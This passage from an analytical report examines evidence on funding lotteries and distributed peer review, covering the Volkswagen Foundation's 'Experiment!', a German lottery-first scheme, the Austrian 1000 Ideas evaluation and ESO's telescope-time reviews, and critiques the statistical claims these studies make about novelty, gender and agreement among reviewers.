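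Today the foundation's panels score proposals from 1 to 9 and vote without seeing one another's scores, according to the SNSF's *Evaluation procedure*. A separate committee sets the funding line. If the line runs through a group of equally good proposals, the committee may draw lots or fund none of them. Funding none saves money for other uses, but any novel proposal in the group loses the small chance it would have had in a draw.

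*Using lotteries to allocate research funding* describes how staff write the proposals' numbers on pieces of paper, put them in opaque capsules and draw the capsules from a transparent bowl while a camera records the process. Heyard and colleagues reported that, as of 2021, the foundation had received no reactions from applicants, positive or negative.

### Half jury, half lottery drum

The Volkswagen Foundation, Germany's largest private research funder, ran "Experiment!" from 2013 to 2021, a programme for daring ideas in the natural sciences, engineering and life sciences. It paid up to €120,000 over at most 18 months. *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren* (Röbbecke and Simon, 2023) evaluated the programme under a contract with the foundation.

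Applicants sent an anonymous outline of up to three pages and a one-page assessment of their own project. The foundation wanted entirely new ideas, so it didn't ask for preliminary results, and it accepted that a project might fail. A jury of eight to ten scientists from various countries, recruited as generalists rather than topic specialists, chose the winners.

Until 2016, the jury made all the choices. From 2017, the foundation added a draw, which made the programme a lottery with bypass. *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, Knoke's article for the foundation, describes the procedure. Staff cut the applications to a shortlist of 80 to 120, and two jury members assessed each of these. The jury then picked the best 15 to 20. All the eligible proposals, including the jury's picks, went into a drum, and the foundation drew the same number again. The Austrian Science Fund later adopted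 a similar half-and-half design.

As in New Zealand, most rejections came before the draw, but here the foundation's staff made the biggest cut. Between 2017 and 2019, a round attracted about 640 applications on average, so a shortlist of 100 would leave out roughly five in six. Ideas that seemed too strange to the staff never entered the draw.

Röbbecke and Simon's study allows this comparison of the years before and after the change:

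| | 2013–2016, jury only | 2017–2019, jury and draw |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 2,303 | 1,924 |
| Grants | 67 | 99 |
| Success rate | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Women among winners surveyed | 8 of 48 | 19 of 75 |
| Under 40 among winners surveyed | 14 of 48 | 37 of 75 |
| Professors among winners surveyed | about 40% | about 39% |

Women's share of the surveyed winners rose from 17% to 25%. With so few people surveyed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Knoke reports that women's share of approved proposals rose similarly, from one in six to one in four, and that the later figure matched their share of applicants.

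The draw probably didn't cause all of this increase. The jury still chose about half of the winners after 2017. If women's share of the jury's picks had stayed at one in six, women would have needed to win a third of the drawn grants to bring the total up to one in four. That is more than their share of applicants, and a draw doesn't tend to favour them. Either the eligible pool contained unusually many women or the jury also started to pick more of them. The jury didn't know applicants' gender in either period, so the draw is less likely to have corrected for simple prejudice against women.

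The change in age is larger, with the share under 40 rising from 29% to 49%, and chance is a less likely explanation. But the timing of the survey could explain it. Röbbecke and Simon contacted the 2013–2016 winners in 2018, two to five years after their awards, and the later winners after about one year. If people gave their age when they answered, the earlier winners would look older for that reason alone. The share of professors hardly changed, which also suggests caution about how much the programme's winners differed. Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* (2020) nonetheless reported, from an interim assessment, that more of the grants were going to junior researchers.

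### Why before and after is a weak comparison

A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the lottery's effects from those of other changes made at the same time. In "Experiment!", the most obvious other change was in funding, as the foundation went from about 17 grants a round to 33. The winners might have been younger even if the jury had simply picked twice as many. Women's participation was also rising in the last rounds, according to Knoke, which would increase their share of winners under any fair procedure.

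A randomised comparison avoids this problem. The foundation could have split each round's eligible proposals in half at random, let the jury choose from one half and drawn lots in the other. Proposals in both halves would have competed in the same year under the same budget, so any difference between the two groups of winners would have come from the selection method or from chance.

"Experiment!" came fairly close to this, although it wasn't set up as a trial. Since 2017, some winners have been drawn at random from the eligible pool, and the jury has picked its favourites from the same pool. Comparing the two groups within each round would show what the jury preferred, even if the applicants changed from year to year. Researchers could score the three-page outlines for novelty, and if the drawn outlines were more novel than the jury's picks, that would mean the jury had been passing over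 novel ideas.

Knoke reports only one such comparison, which concerns output. Ulrike Bischler, who ran the programme for the foundation, says that 60% of projects in each group led to publications, and that the numbers of articles and patent applications didn't differ. She concludes that the foundation hadn't sacrificed quality for diversity.

That conclusion is a bit strong. Even if the figures cover all 117 grants made from 2017 onwards, each group would contain fewer than 60 projects, so the comparison could easily have missed a true difference of 15 percentage points. Whether a project led to a publication is also a crude measure for a programme meant to fund radical ideas and tolerate failure, because it counts a routine paper as much as a discovery. The result does fit the evidence from the US heart institute that reviewers' scores are a poor guide to which of several good proposals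 will do better.

Even a perfect comparison within the pool would miss any effect of a lottery on what people submit. To detect that effect, a funder would have to vary the rules before people apply. Mutz and Daniel (2023) use "Experiment!" to discuss how to evaluate lotteries and propose a doubly randomised preference trial. Such a trial randomly splits people into a group that chooses between two procedures and a group that is randomly assigned one. Researchers can then separate the effect of a procedure from the effect of attracting people who like it. This could matter for novelty if scientists with unusual ideas are the ones who prefer a lottery.

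### What the German winners thought

Röbbecke and Simon also surveyed winners, and 123 replied (75% of those contacted). Over 80% said that new methods were a relevant feature of their own project. Lotteries encourage applications for risky research, according to 77%, and give such research a better chance of funding, according to 74%.

These are opinions about lotteries in general, from people who had all won grants. They don't show whether the later applications were riskier. The foundation didn't tell winners whether the jury or the draw had selected them, so they couldn't compare the two routes from experience. Röbbecke and Simon wanted to survey rejected applicants but lacked the resources. They also interviewed 37 winners, one of whom thought the draw gave a second chance to ideas that the jury might find too exotic. This is plausible, provided the jury had at least judged such ideas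 eligible.

About 70% of winners saw a danger that a draw would select weaker projects, and 53% thought a grant won by lot might carry less prestige. The second fear doesn't seem to have come true here. The Volkswagen Foundation (2023) says that winning an "Experiment!" grant improved people's reputations and helped their careers. Simon, quoted by Knoke, attributes this largely to the foundation's standing and suspects that it might have gone differently for a lesser-known funder.

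Several winners valued the short application more than the draw. They told Röbbecke and Simon that other German funders expect long proposals with preliminary results and publications in the field, which someone with an entirely new idea can't provide. One said that scientists therefore build a safe component into their proposals and don't quite propose what they want to do. If that is common, dropping the demand for preliminary work may do more for novelty than drawing lots. "Experiment!" had used short, anonymous outlines since it began, so comparing the years before and after 2017 can't show what effect the outlines had.

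### Funding the search for an idea

The foundation's newer programme, "Night Science", supports scientists even earlier in the research process, while they are looking for ideas and don't yet have a clear hypothesis. They work in pairs from different institutions. According to the Volkswagen Foundation's *Night Science*, each pair can receive up to €200,000 for a year that began in April 2026. They can spend it on expenses such as research trips or time off from teaching, and they attend three workshops on creative thinking. At the end, they report on how their ideas developed instead of writing a conventional research report.

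The first call attracted 54 applications. The foundation checked their form and content, entered 32 (59%) in a draw, and funded ten, all chosen by lot. Each application in the draw had a 31% chance of funding. A larger share of applications reached the draw than in "Experiment!" or the early Explorer Grants.

A team at TU Dortmund University is studying how the programme affects the participants' creativity. The 22 pairs that lost the draw differ from the ten that won only by chance, so the team could estimate the effect of the money and workshops by following both groups. But ten pairs is a very small sample, and the comparison would not measure the effect of choosing participants by lot. For that, the team would need to know which of the 32 pairs a jury would have chosen.

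### Drawing lots before anyone writes a proposal

The funder of the lottery-first scheme that Luebber and colleagues studied was the German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'* (2025). Staff checked that applicants' short outlines were eligible, then selected 500 applicants by lottery to write full proposals.

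Compared with the funder's earlier procedure, submissions from women rose by 10% and funded projects from women by 23%. Awards per submission from women therefore rose by only about 12%, and the rest of the increase in awards came from more women applying. Times Higher Education mistakenly describes the 23% increase as a rise of almost a quarter in women's chance of success.

This is another before-and-after comparison, so the same doubts apply. The draw can't have raised women's chances by itself, because on average it selects men and women in the proportions in which they applied. Any further gain must have come from chance, from who completed a full proposal, or from how reviewers judged those proposals. Sören Krach, one of the researchers, points to the effort of applying. Writing a long proposal that will probably fail is harder for people with little free time or job security, and a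 short outline takes much less work. This is plausible, but it supports short outlines as much as lotteries.

Luebber and colleagues estimated the working time of applicants, reviewers and staff, and put the total cost 68% below that of a conventional single-stage review in which everyone writes a full proposal. They did not compare it with the funder's own earlier procedure. A large saving is unsurprising when most applicants write only a paragraph or two. If 500 of 5,000 applicants go on to write full proposals, nine in ten avoid that work. New Zealand's applicants wrote the whole application before the draw, and most saved no time.

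Satisfaction with the German procedure was high, and about half of the applicants preferred it to a conventional one. Luebber and colleagues examined women's participation, cost and acceptance, but didn't measure novelty. It is also risky to generalise from their results, because a scheme for innovation in higher education may attract quite different proposals from a scheme for laboratory science.

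A draw before review could in principle help novel proposals a little, even if reviewers dislike them. In the earlier example of 200 proposals and 20 grants, the panel ranks two novel proposals in the top 20 and eight more between 21st and 60th. If a draw removes half of the proposals before review, the panel has to go down to about 40th place in its original ranking to award all 20 grants. If the eight are spread evenly, the top 40 includes six novel proposals. About half of those would survive the draw, so the panel would fund three on average instead of two.

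That is nearly as many as the 3.3 from drawing lots among the whole fundable pool, and most applicants would have written only an outline. The drawback is that half of the best proposals, novel or not, never reach a reviewer. Krach told Times Higher Education that critics often object that great ideas are lost this way. Luebber replied that hardly any data show another system is better at finding them.

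## Did Austria's 1000 Ideas lottery bring in more novel research?

An Austrian evaluation tested whether a lottery helped novel research, which none of the studies from New Zealand, Switzerland or Germany did. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF), a public funder of basic research, commissioned the evaluation for 1000 Ideas, its programme for unconventional early-stage projects, launched in 2019. In *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) conclude that the lottery made applicants with more novel publication records more likely to win. Vingre, the lead evaluator, writes in *Funding high-risk research* that the lottery "changes what gets funded".

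The evidence that the lottery brought in more novel research is weak. Winners and losers of a fair draw should differ only by luck, but very few people lost this one, which leaves few losers to compare with the winners. 1000 Ideas may well fund unusual research, but the wording of its calls and the choices of its reviewers probably contribute more to that than the lottery does.

### From application to draw

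The fund asks for "radically new and daring" ideas and tells applicants that the courage to fail matters more than the chance of success. Grants pay up to about €175,000 over two years. Applicants submit seven anonymous pages, and the reviewers see no CV.

Two members of the fund's Scientific Board score each proposal from 1 to 5 on its potential to transform a field and on its approach to the research and its risks. Proposals that average about 4 or more go to two members of an international jury, as 50 to 60 of about 220 did in one recent call. The Board also lists proposals with a lower average whose two scores differ by more than two points, such as a 5 and a 2. There were about ten of these in the same call. Jury members can review them but don't have to, so divisive proposals get only modest protection.

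The jury then meets, recommends some proposals for immediate funding and labels others "worthy of funding". The Board uses sealed letters to draw winners from the worthy proposals, funding about as many this way as the jury recommended. This makes 1000 Ideas a lottery with bypass, like the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!". Winners don't learn whether they were chosen by the jury or the draw. Applicants who lose the draw may resubmit to the next call, but those rejected earlier must skip that call.

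The evaluation counts 1,135 applications and 107 grants over five calls between 2020 and 2025, a success rate of 9%. This count leaves out many applications that failed the formal check. In 2024, for example, FWF received 250 applications and sent 212 to review.

### How many people lost the draw?

Vingre and colleagues don't report how many proposals lost the lottery, but their survey allows a good estimate. One chart shows 39 respondents whose proposals entered the lottery and 30 who won funding without it. The chart includes all 63 winners who took the survey, so 33 of the 39 must have won the draw and six lost. About 29% of unfunded applicants took the survey, which suggests roughly 20 proposals lost the draw over the life of the programme.

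The fund's records fit this estimate. The tables of board decisions in FWF (2021), FWF (2022), FWF (2024) and FWF (2025) list 10, 4, 7 and 2 rejected 1000 Ideas applications in a class called C1, and nearly all the other rejected applications in the lowest class or in none. C1 probably holds the proposals that lost the draw. If so, 23 proposals lost the draw in those four calls, after reviewers had turned down more than 700 others, so the draw accounted for about 3% of rejections after the formal check.

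Roughly half of the 83 grants in those calls came from the draw, and a proposal in the pool had about a two-in-three chance of winning. Even a perfect method of choosing from the pool could therefore have changed only a limited number of grants.

### The result that a fair draw shouldn't produce

To test for novelty, Vingre and colleagues measured the papers that applicants had published before the decision, using 792 applications. They then estimated how the chance of funding changed with each measure, separately for proposals inside and outside the lottery. Each figure below is the percentage-point change in the chance of funding associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that measure. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

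| Trait of the applicant's past papers | Outside the lottery | Inside the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Citation impact | −0.2 | −15.8* |
| Interdisciplinarity | −2.0* | +10.5* |
| Distance from earlier texts | −2.0 | +3.3 |
| Disruption | −0.4 | +52.6 |
| Citations in policy documents | −38.0* | −30.9 |

Vingre and colleagues' results don't support their inference that the lottery weakened the fund's reliance on past citations and gave more weight to novelty. Outside the lottery, citation impact made no detectable difference, so there was no reliance to weaken. Inside it, highly cited applicants did markedly worse, but the draw used sealed letters, so it couldn't penalise applicants for their citations or give extra weight to interdisciplinary authors.

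Some of the estimates are also too large to take literally. Outside the lottery, only about one application in 20 won, so no realistic change in an applicant's record could lower the chance by 38 points. Many applicants have no policy citations and a few have a great many, which can make estimates from a model like this unreliable. Inside the lottery, most people won, and an extra 52.6 points would raise a typical applicant's chance close to or above 100%.

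The significant results inside the lottery could be due to chance. With five independent tests and a fair draw, there is a 23% probability that at least one would pass the 5% threshold. The probability that two or more would pass is only about 2%, which makes luck a somewhat unlikely explanation. However, neither result would remain significant after the standard correction for running five tests. The significance calculation also assumes a reasonably large sample, and with only about 20 losers, a few people's records could determine the result.

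The regression output suggests there were few losers. In this type of model, a trait's effect on the chance of success is its coefficient multiplied by the average of *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is each applicant's estimated chance of winning. For interdisciplinarity inside the lottery, the published coefficients give an average of about 0.18. A success rate of either 77% or 23% would produce that figure, but 23% would require well over 100 losers, far more than the survey or the board tables suggest.

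Vingre and colleagues' data cleaning could also have created a pattern. When an applicant eventually won a 1000 Ideas grant, the researchers kept only the first successful application and deleted any earlier failures. Suppose 20 applicants with broad publication records and 20 with narrow ones enter a fair draw, and ten of each win. The following year, four of the broad losers resubmit and win outright, but none of the narrow losers do. Deleting those four earlier losses leaves ten wins in 16 for broad applicants and ten in 20 for narrow ones, so the draw seems to favour breadth by 12.5 percentage points.

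This cleaning rule could bias the results in either direction, depending on who resubmits and wins. It might also explain the odd result for citations. Highly cited scientists may have other funding and less reason to resubmit. Their losses would then stay in the data while those of less cited applicants were removed.

Vingre and colleagues warn that their results are only indicative because few applications reached the draw. But if the draw was fair, a larger sample would shrink the estimated effect towards zero rather than confirm it more precisely.

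### Breadth isn't novelty

The evaluation measures "novel interdisciplinarity" by the diversity of scientific fields in a paper's references, so even a real preference for interdisciplinary applicants wouldn't show that the lottery favoured novelty. An economist who has cited climate science in every paper for 20 years would score highly without combining the two fields in a new way. The text measure comes closer to measuring novelty, and it had no clear relation to success inside the lottery (3.3 points, with a standard error of 8.7).

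All these measures also describe applicants' past papers, even though the programme invites people to depart from their previous work. The fund has the proposals, so it could let researchers score them directly, under whatever confidentiality rules it needs.

As with "Experiment!", the most useful comparison would be between proposals that won the draw and those the jury funded outright. Each group contains around 50 proposals, which makes this far better than comparing the draw's winners with its 20 losers. Comparing all the proposals that passed the jury with all those that didn't would show whether reviewers had a preference at earlier stages. The published regressions make neither comparison. Outside the lottery, they compare outright winners with rejected applicants and leave out the other proposals that passed the jury.

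### Did the jury or the draw pick riskier ideas?

The survey does allow such a comparison for risk. Vingre and colleagues asked applicants whether they agreed that their project was a risky idea with a significant chance of failure. Among outright winners, 57% strongly agreed, compared with 46% of those who entered the lottery and 40% of those whom reviewers had rejected earlier.

Taken at face value, this means reviewers were choosing risky projects and the jury's favourites were riskier than the proposals it left to the draw. In that case, a fund that wanted more risk should have let the jury pick more of the winners. Applicants didn't know whether the jury or the draw had selected them, so knowing this can't have biased the comparison. But the groups are small, and chance could easily produce a gap of this size: 17 of 30 strongly agreed in one group and 18 of 39 in the other.

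The answers about novelty are even less informative. 86% of winners and 84% of unfunded applicants strongly agreed that their project offered novel or unconventional ideas. Winners were somewhat less likely to claim new interdisciplinary perspectives (40% against 49%) or a challenge to their field's core assumptions (31% against 38%). Neither difference is statistically significant, but both are the opposite of what we would expect if the procedure as a whole favoured the most unconventional proposals.

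### What happened after the award

Vingre and colleagues also examined whether people's research changed after they won. For both funded and unfunded applicants, they compared papers from the three years before the decision with those from the three years after. Only the first three calls, which produced 66 grants, are old enough for this comparison.

Interdisciplinarity rose by 0.027 more among winners than among unfunded applicants, about a sixth of a standard deviation. It rose by 0.023 more among winners than among recipients of the fund's ordinary project grants, a difference significant only at the looser 10% level. The evaluation found no clear effect on citations or disruption. The estimate for text novelty was slightly negative, and the margin of error allows for at most a small increase.

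The rise in interdisciplinarity may be real, but the comparison measures the effect of having a grant, not of being chosen by lot. Someone who wins money for a project that spans two fields will cite both in the resulting papers. Comparing lottery winners with lottery losers would have been a true experiment on the effect of the money, but with so few losers it could have detected only a very large difference.

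The other main finding was that citation results were more spread out than in the ordinary grant programme. Vingre and colleagues treat this as a sign that 1000 Ideas supports riskier research. They measured the spread that remained after allowing for differences between people and for average changes over time:

| Standard deviation of citation results | Ordinary grants | 1000 Ideas |
|---|---|---|
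| Funded applicants | 2.45 | 3.01 |
| Unfunded applicants | 2.52 | 2.97 |

The gap in spread between the two programmes is 0.45 among unfunded applicants and 0.56 among funded ones, so about four fifths of the extra spread appears without any 1000 Ideas money. Vingre and colleagues still conclude that the extra spread comes from the conditions of the funding. The gap is statistically significant only among funded applicants.

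The simplest explanation is that the programme attracts people whose citation results already vary more. Within 1000 Ideas, results varied significantly more among funded applicants than unfunded ones on the test the evaluation used, but the standard deviations differ by only 0.04. These figures don't show whether projects drawn by lottery had more varied results than those the jury picked.

### The call and the draw

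Judging by the survey, the 1000 Ideas call influenced what people proposed more than the lottery did. Some 48% of winners and 44% of unfunded applicants said their idea was entirely new and had been prompted by the call. About three quarters of each group named the chance to do more unconventional research than before as a major reason for applying. Of the winners, 56% said their project wouldn't have happened without the grant.

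Far fewer people said that the selection method had affected them:

| Share who agreed | Winners | Unfunded applicants |
|---|---|---|
| The lottery influenced my decision to apply | 16% | 18% |
| Anonymity influenced my decision to apply | 23% | 25% |
| The lottery influenced how I prepared the application | 15% | 16% |
| Anonymity influenced how I prepared the application | 35% | 31% |

Only 60% of winners and 48% of unfunded applicants strongly agreed that they had known about the draw when they applied. Better publicity might make the draw more influential, though applicants in New Zealand also mostly said that a lottery hadn't changed how they wrote their proposals.

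Small grants may also matter, because a fund can afford more failures at €150,000 each than at €450,000 each. Keeping the application short and not requiring extensive preliminary results could have a similar effect. One winner said that other funders always want strong preliminary experiments and expect applicants to be experts in every field involved.

1000 Ideas has combined all these features from the start, so comparing it with ordinary grants can't show how much each contributes. The fund is considering two calls a year instead of one. If it goes ahead, it could randomly choose which calls to announce a draw for, then compare the proposals submitted with and without one.

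### Does hiding names help novel ideas?

Removing applicants' names could help people propose work outside their established field, since reviewers can't hold an unfamiliar record against them. All the postdoctoral researchers Vingre and colleagues interviewed thought they had benefited. Reviewers said the drawback is that they can't judge whether an applicant is able to do the work. This makes the programme riskier but doesn't necessarily make the research it funds more novel.

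Anonymity is also imperfect. Among winners, 84% said it was simple to keep their proposal anonymous, compared with 67% of unfunded applicants. Jury members are not allowed to look people up online, and many work outside Austria. The Board members who do the first screening belong to the Austrian research community and are more likely to recognise an applicant. One reviewer works in a field where only seven other people have the same skills, and had guessed an applicant's identity twice and was right once.

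In the regressions, an applicant's past citation impact had almost no relation to the chance of winning outside the lottery. This is encouraging, because it is what we would expect if reviewers were ignoring reputation. But Vingre and colleagues don't report the same analysis for the ordinary grants, where reviewers see applicants' names, so it is unclear whether anonymity made the difference.

The small disadvantage for interdisciplinary applicants is harder to interpret. In the European Research Council and Sinergia studies, panels might have disliked unconventional CVs or unconventional plans. The 1000 Ideas reviewers saw no CVs, so if this disadvantage is real, it must come mostly from the proposals, and hiding names wouldn't fix it. The programme had no non-anonymous version for comparison, so the evaluation can't show whether anonymity increased the number of novel projects or only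 made the process seem fairer.

### Failure and what came next

Of the 56 winners who answered a question about failure, 12 (21%) said that a major approach or hypothesis hadn't worked out. Another 25 were still working on their projects, so the share among finished projects was 12 in 31, or 39%. That rate is reasonable for a programme meant to fund risky research, but it is weak evidence of novelty because conventional projects can fail too.

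The evaluation describes the failures as productive. In its survey, 34 winners agreed that their project had yielded valuable insights even though the original approach hadn't worked, and nobody disagreed. But only 12 winners had reported a failure, so most of the 34 can't have been describing one. Among winners, 34% said their project's high risk made it hard to publish, while 49% disagreed.

Unconventional projects usually need support from ordinary funders once a small grant runs out. At the time of the survey, 14% of winners had secured money to build on their results, and 62% planned to apply later. Twelve winners reported receiving a total of €6.2 million in follow-on funding, and 16 reported seeking a total of €7.4 million. The headline claim that every euro invested brought in about three more comes from a separate reporting system, which recorded €47.5 million and may include large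 grants only partly related to the original projects.

Rejection may push people back towards safer work. One in seven unfunded applicants said they had sent, or would send, a less novel and less risky version of their idea to another funder, and 37% said they would drop the idea.

### Acceptance and the fund's response

Most applicants accepted the lottery for this programme (81% of winners and 57% of unfunded applicants). Fewer supported lotteries for other types of grant (65% of winners and 39% of unfunded applicants). About half of each group associated the draw with a greater risk of funding poor projects. Anonymity was much more popular, and 97% of winners and 85% of unfunded applicants favoured it for 1000 Ideas.

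Applicants also seem confused about whether the lottery or the reviewers rejected them. One survey question, meant for people who had lost the draw and resubmitted, asked how much they had revised their proposals. It received 42 substantive answers, although only about six respondents had lost the draw. The evaluation's conclusion that lottery losers tend to make modest revisions therefore rests largely on answers from people whom the reviewers had rejected.

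In its response, FWF says it will keep 1000 Ideas as a separate programme with small grants and anonymous review, and will consider using anonymity or lotteries elsewhere. It is also looking at ways to involve more international reviewers, which could reduce the chance that Board members recognise applicants. These plans depend on its budget for 2027 to 2029.

The fund will keep using the draw flexibly, depending on the competition and the quality of applications. It promises to set the criteria for using the draw in advance and to report on them afterwards. Those reports would be much more useful if they included the number of proposals that entered and lost each draw, which the evaluation omits.

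## What did distributed peer review at the European Southern Observatory show?

Unlike a lottery, distributed peer review leaves every decision to reviewers, who are also the applicants. The European Southern Observatory (ESO), an intergovernmental organisation with telescopes in Chile, tested this in 2018 and has used it to award telescope time since 2022. ESO's applicants agree with one another about as often as its panel members do before they meet. We don't know whether applicants favour novel proposals more than panel members do, because ESO's published results don't include a measure of novelty or risk.

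### More proposals than anyone could read

ESO was receiving about 900 proposals every six months, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020). Thirteen panels of six astronomers assessed them, and each panel member typically had to read more than 70. *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots* (Singh Chawla, 2020) reports that astronomers requested three to four times the available observing time on most instruments, and eight to ten times on the most popular.

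Michael Merrifield had 113 proposals to review for ESO when he and Donald Saari wrote *Telescope Time Without Tears*. At 15 minutes to read each proposal and five to grade it and write comments, the work would take about 38 hours. ESO gave him three weeks to do it alongside his normal job. Merrifield and Saari also doubted that anyone could apply the same standard to the first proposal and the 113th.

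ESO tried to reduce reviewers' workload by halving the number of panel members who read each proposal before the meeting, from up to six to three, and by no longer discussing the bottom 30% in panels. ESO acknowledges in *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* that discarding proposals this early made the feedback on them much worse. Recruiting more panel members wasn't a lasting solution, because cost and logistics limit how large a committee can get, as Patat, Kerzendorf and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Distributed Peer Review Experiment*.

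### A reward for agreeing with everyone else

Merrifield and Saari didn't want reviewers' personal preferences. They wanted each reviewer to rank a handful of proposals in the order in which the astronomical community would rank them. The observatory would combine these rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives a proposal one point for every rival a voter places below it. It would then score each reviewer on how well their ranking matched the combined one:

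*Q* = 1 − (total number of places by which the two rankings differ) ÷ (*m*²/2, rounded down)

Here *m* is the number of proposals the reviewer ranked. A perfect match scores 1 and an exact reversal scores 0. A reviewer's own proposal would move up the final list if their *Q* was high and down if it was low, by perhaps ten places in a list of 100. This was meant to stop people from reviewing carelessly or voting down their rivals.

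The reward also discourages honest support for an unusual idea. Suppose a reviewer has eight proposals and thinks a speculative one is the best, but expects the community to rank it sixth. If she predicts the community's ranking perfectly and submits it, her *Q* is 1. If she instead moves the speculative proposal to first, it is five places out and five others are each one place out, for a total of ten places, and *Q* falls to 1 − 10/32, or 0.69.

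Merrifield and Saari suggested rewarding a *Q* above 0.6, so this one honest judgement wouldn't by itself lose her the reward. But her forecasts of the other seven will be wrong too, and a reviewer already near the cutoff would risk losing the reward by supporting a proposal that others are likely to rate poorly.

They themselves warned of this danger, which they called "conservative mediocrity". Their remedy was to tell all applicants to support exciting speculative proposals, so that each reviewer would expect the others to do so. This might work if reviewers agreed on which speculative proposals were exciting. But in Gallo and Schmaling's experiment, scores varied more for riskier proposals, which suggests that a reviewer would often guess wrong about which ones the others would support.

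ESO's rules include Merrifield and Saari's penalty for failing to review, which is automatic rejection of the reviewer's own proposal, but not the reward. ESO asks reviewers to grade the science and not to guess what grade would get a proposal scheduled. It weights every reviewer's grade equally.

### The 2018 experiment

The Gemini Observatory tried distributed peer review before the European Southern Observatory did. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) describes a trial with volunteers who had led Canadian proposals. The applicants' ranking showed some correlation with the regular committee's, but the proposals that the committee rated highest weren't in the trial. Some people who declined to take part said they expected to win telescope time anyway. Gemini later used distributed review for a fast channel limited to 10% of its telescope time.

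ESO ran a larger experiment in the round that opened in August 2018, when 172 lead applicants volunteered, 23% of the total. Each submitted one proposal and received eight to review. The regular panels assessed the same proposals, so the two methods could be compared directly. Only the panels' decisions counted, so volunteers couldn't gain by marking down a rival, and the experiment couldn't test how applicants behave when telescope time is at stake.

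Kerzendorf and colleagues assigned proposals to reviewers in two ways. They sorted 60 volunteers into four broad fields, such as galaxies or stellar evolution, and gave each volunteer a random selection of proposals from their own field. This imitated ESO's usual panels. For the other 112, a computer compared the text of each proposal with the reviewer's published papers.

The program turned each text into a list of numbers, one per word, giving more weight to words that are frequent in that text but rare in others. It then calculated how similar each proposal's list was to the list for a reviewer's papers. A proposal about supernovae would match an astronomer who had written several papers on them, even if the proposal and the astronomer were in different official categories. Each reviewer received the four most similar proposals available, two of middling similarity and two of the least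 similar.

When the program predicted that a reviewer knew nothing about a topic, the reviewer agreed about 80% of the time. Its predictions directly contradicted the reviewer's self-assessment in only about 10% of cases, for example by classifying a self-declared novice as an expert.

Of the 172 volunteers, 167 finished on time. In a questionnaire, 106 of 147 said they had spent more than half an hour on each proposal, far longer than Merrifield could spend on each of his 113. When asked how well they had judged proposals outside their own fields, 91 said they had struggled or might have been unfair.

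Grades hardly varied with reviewers' expertise. Kerzendorf and colleagues found that specialists may have graded more harshly, as they did in the Harvard experiment, but the difference was marginal.

### How often did reviewers agree?

To measure agreement between two rankings, ESO divides each into quarters and calculates what share of one's top quarter is also in the other's. For example, if two reviewers rank the same 40 proposals, each has ten in the top quarter. They would share all ten if they agreed perfectly, and 2.5 on average if they ranked at random. If they share four, their agreement is 40%.

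ESO already had a benchmark for this statistic. *Peer-review under review* (2018), by ESO's Ferdinando Patat, had examined how well its panel members agreed before their meetings, using about 15,000 proposals. Kerzendorf and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups of reviewers from the experiment and compared their average grades in the same way:

| Rankings compared | Overlap of the top quarters |
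|---|---|
| Two random rankings | 25% |
| One applicant and another | 34% |
| One panel member and another | 33% |
| Average of three applicants and average of three others | 41% |
| Average of three panel members and average of three others | 45% |
| All applicants and the panels, before the panels met | 37% |
| All applicants and the panels, after the panels met | 26% |

Applicants were therefore about as consistent as panel members, and neither group was very consistent. Chance alone would give an overlap of 25%, so 41% is only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement ((41 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 0.21). Text matching made no detectable difference to agreement compared with random assignment within fields. Junior reviewers agreed with one another less than senior ones did (22% against 32%), but there were only 37 junior reviewers, and Kerzendorf and colleagues don't put much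 trust in the difference.

These figures also weaken the case for Merrifield and Saari's reward. They assumed in their simulation that a competent reviewer could correctly order any two proposals more than ten places apart in a list of 100. ESO's reviewers were far less accurate than that, so luck would have decided many of the rewards.

The last two rows of the table show whether the two systems pick the same proposals, which is what matters most to an applicant. Before the panels met, the overlap was 37%. A simulation based on the benchmark study predicted about 51%, with a standard deviation of 11 points, so a result this low would occur by chance about one time in ten. Individual applicants agreed with individual panel members (31%) almost as often as with each other, which suggests that the two groups had similar tastes.

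After the panels met, their top choices no longer matched the applicants' any better than chance. Among the 136 proposals that survived the early cut, the applicants' top quarter and the panels' top quarter each contained 34 proposals and had nine in common, where chance alone would give eight or nine.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the early cut removed 36 proposals that the panels considered weak, and reviewers agree most easily about the extremes. The meetings then reordered the remaining proposals, and only 56% of those in the panels' top quarter beforehand were still there afterwards. With so few proposals, the overlap of 26% also has a standard deviation of about ten percentage points.

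Kerzendorf and colleagues conclude that distributed review is "statistically the same" as a traditional panel. That is a fair description of how much reviewers disagree before any discussion. But an applicant could easily win telescope time under one system and not the other, and we can't tell from the experiment which system chose better, because nobody compared the rankings with later discoveries.

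We also can't tell from this experiment whether applicants or panels chose more novel projects. The top grade was for "breakthrough science", and reviewers had to consider whether the observations would add significantly to knowledge of the field, but they gave only one overall grade, so we can't separate risk from importance. If the panel meetings had lowered the rankings of novel proposals, as they seem to have done slightly at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the applicants' favourites would have been more novel than the panels' final choices. ESO has both rankings and the proposals, so it could still check this by scoring the texts for novelty.

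### From experiment to routine

ESO began using distributed review for real decisions in 2022. *The First Results of Distributed Peer Review at ESO Show Promising Outcomes* (Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues, 2023) describes the first two rounds. Applicants reviewed proposals that asked for up to 16 hours of observing, with some exceptions, and panels reviewed the rest. Distributed review therefore covered about half of the proposals but only about 20% of the telescope time. In the first round, 379 reviewers handled 435 proposals, and each proposal was due to receive ten reviews.

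All the reviewers delivered on time, and their grades followed the same statistical pattern as those panel members give before a meeting. Most of the reported benefit is in the feedback. Most rejected applicants rated the panels' comments as not useful or only somewhat useful, while comments from distributed review got mostly favourable ratings. Only about 30% of applicants responded, though. The comparison is also a bit unequal, because applicants get one joint comment from a panel but up to ten from distributed review, which gives them a better chance of finding something useful.

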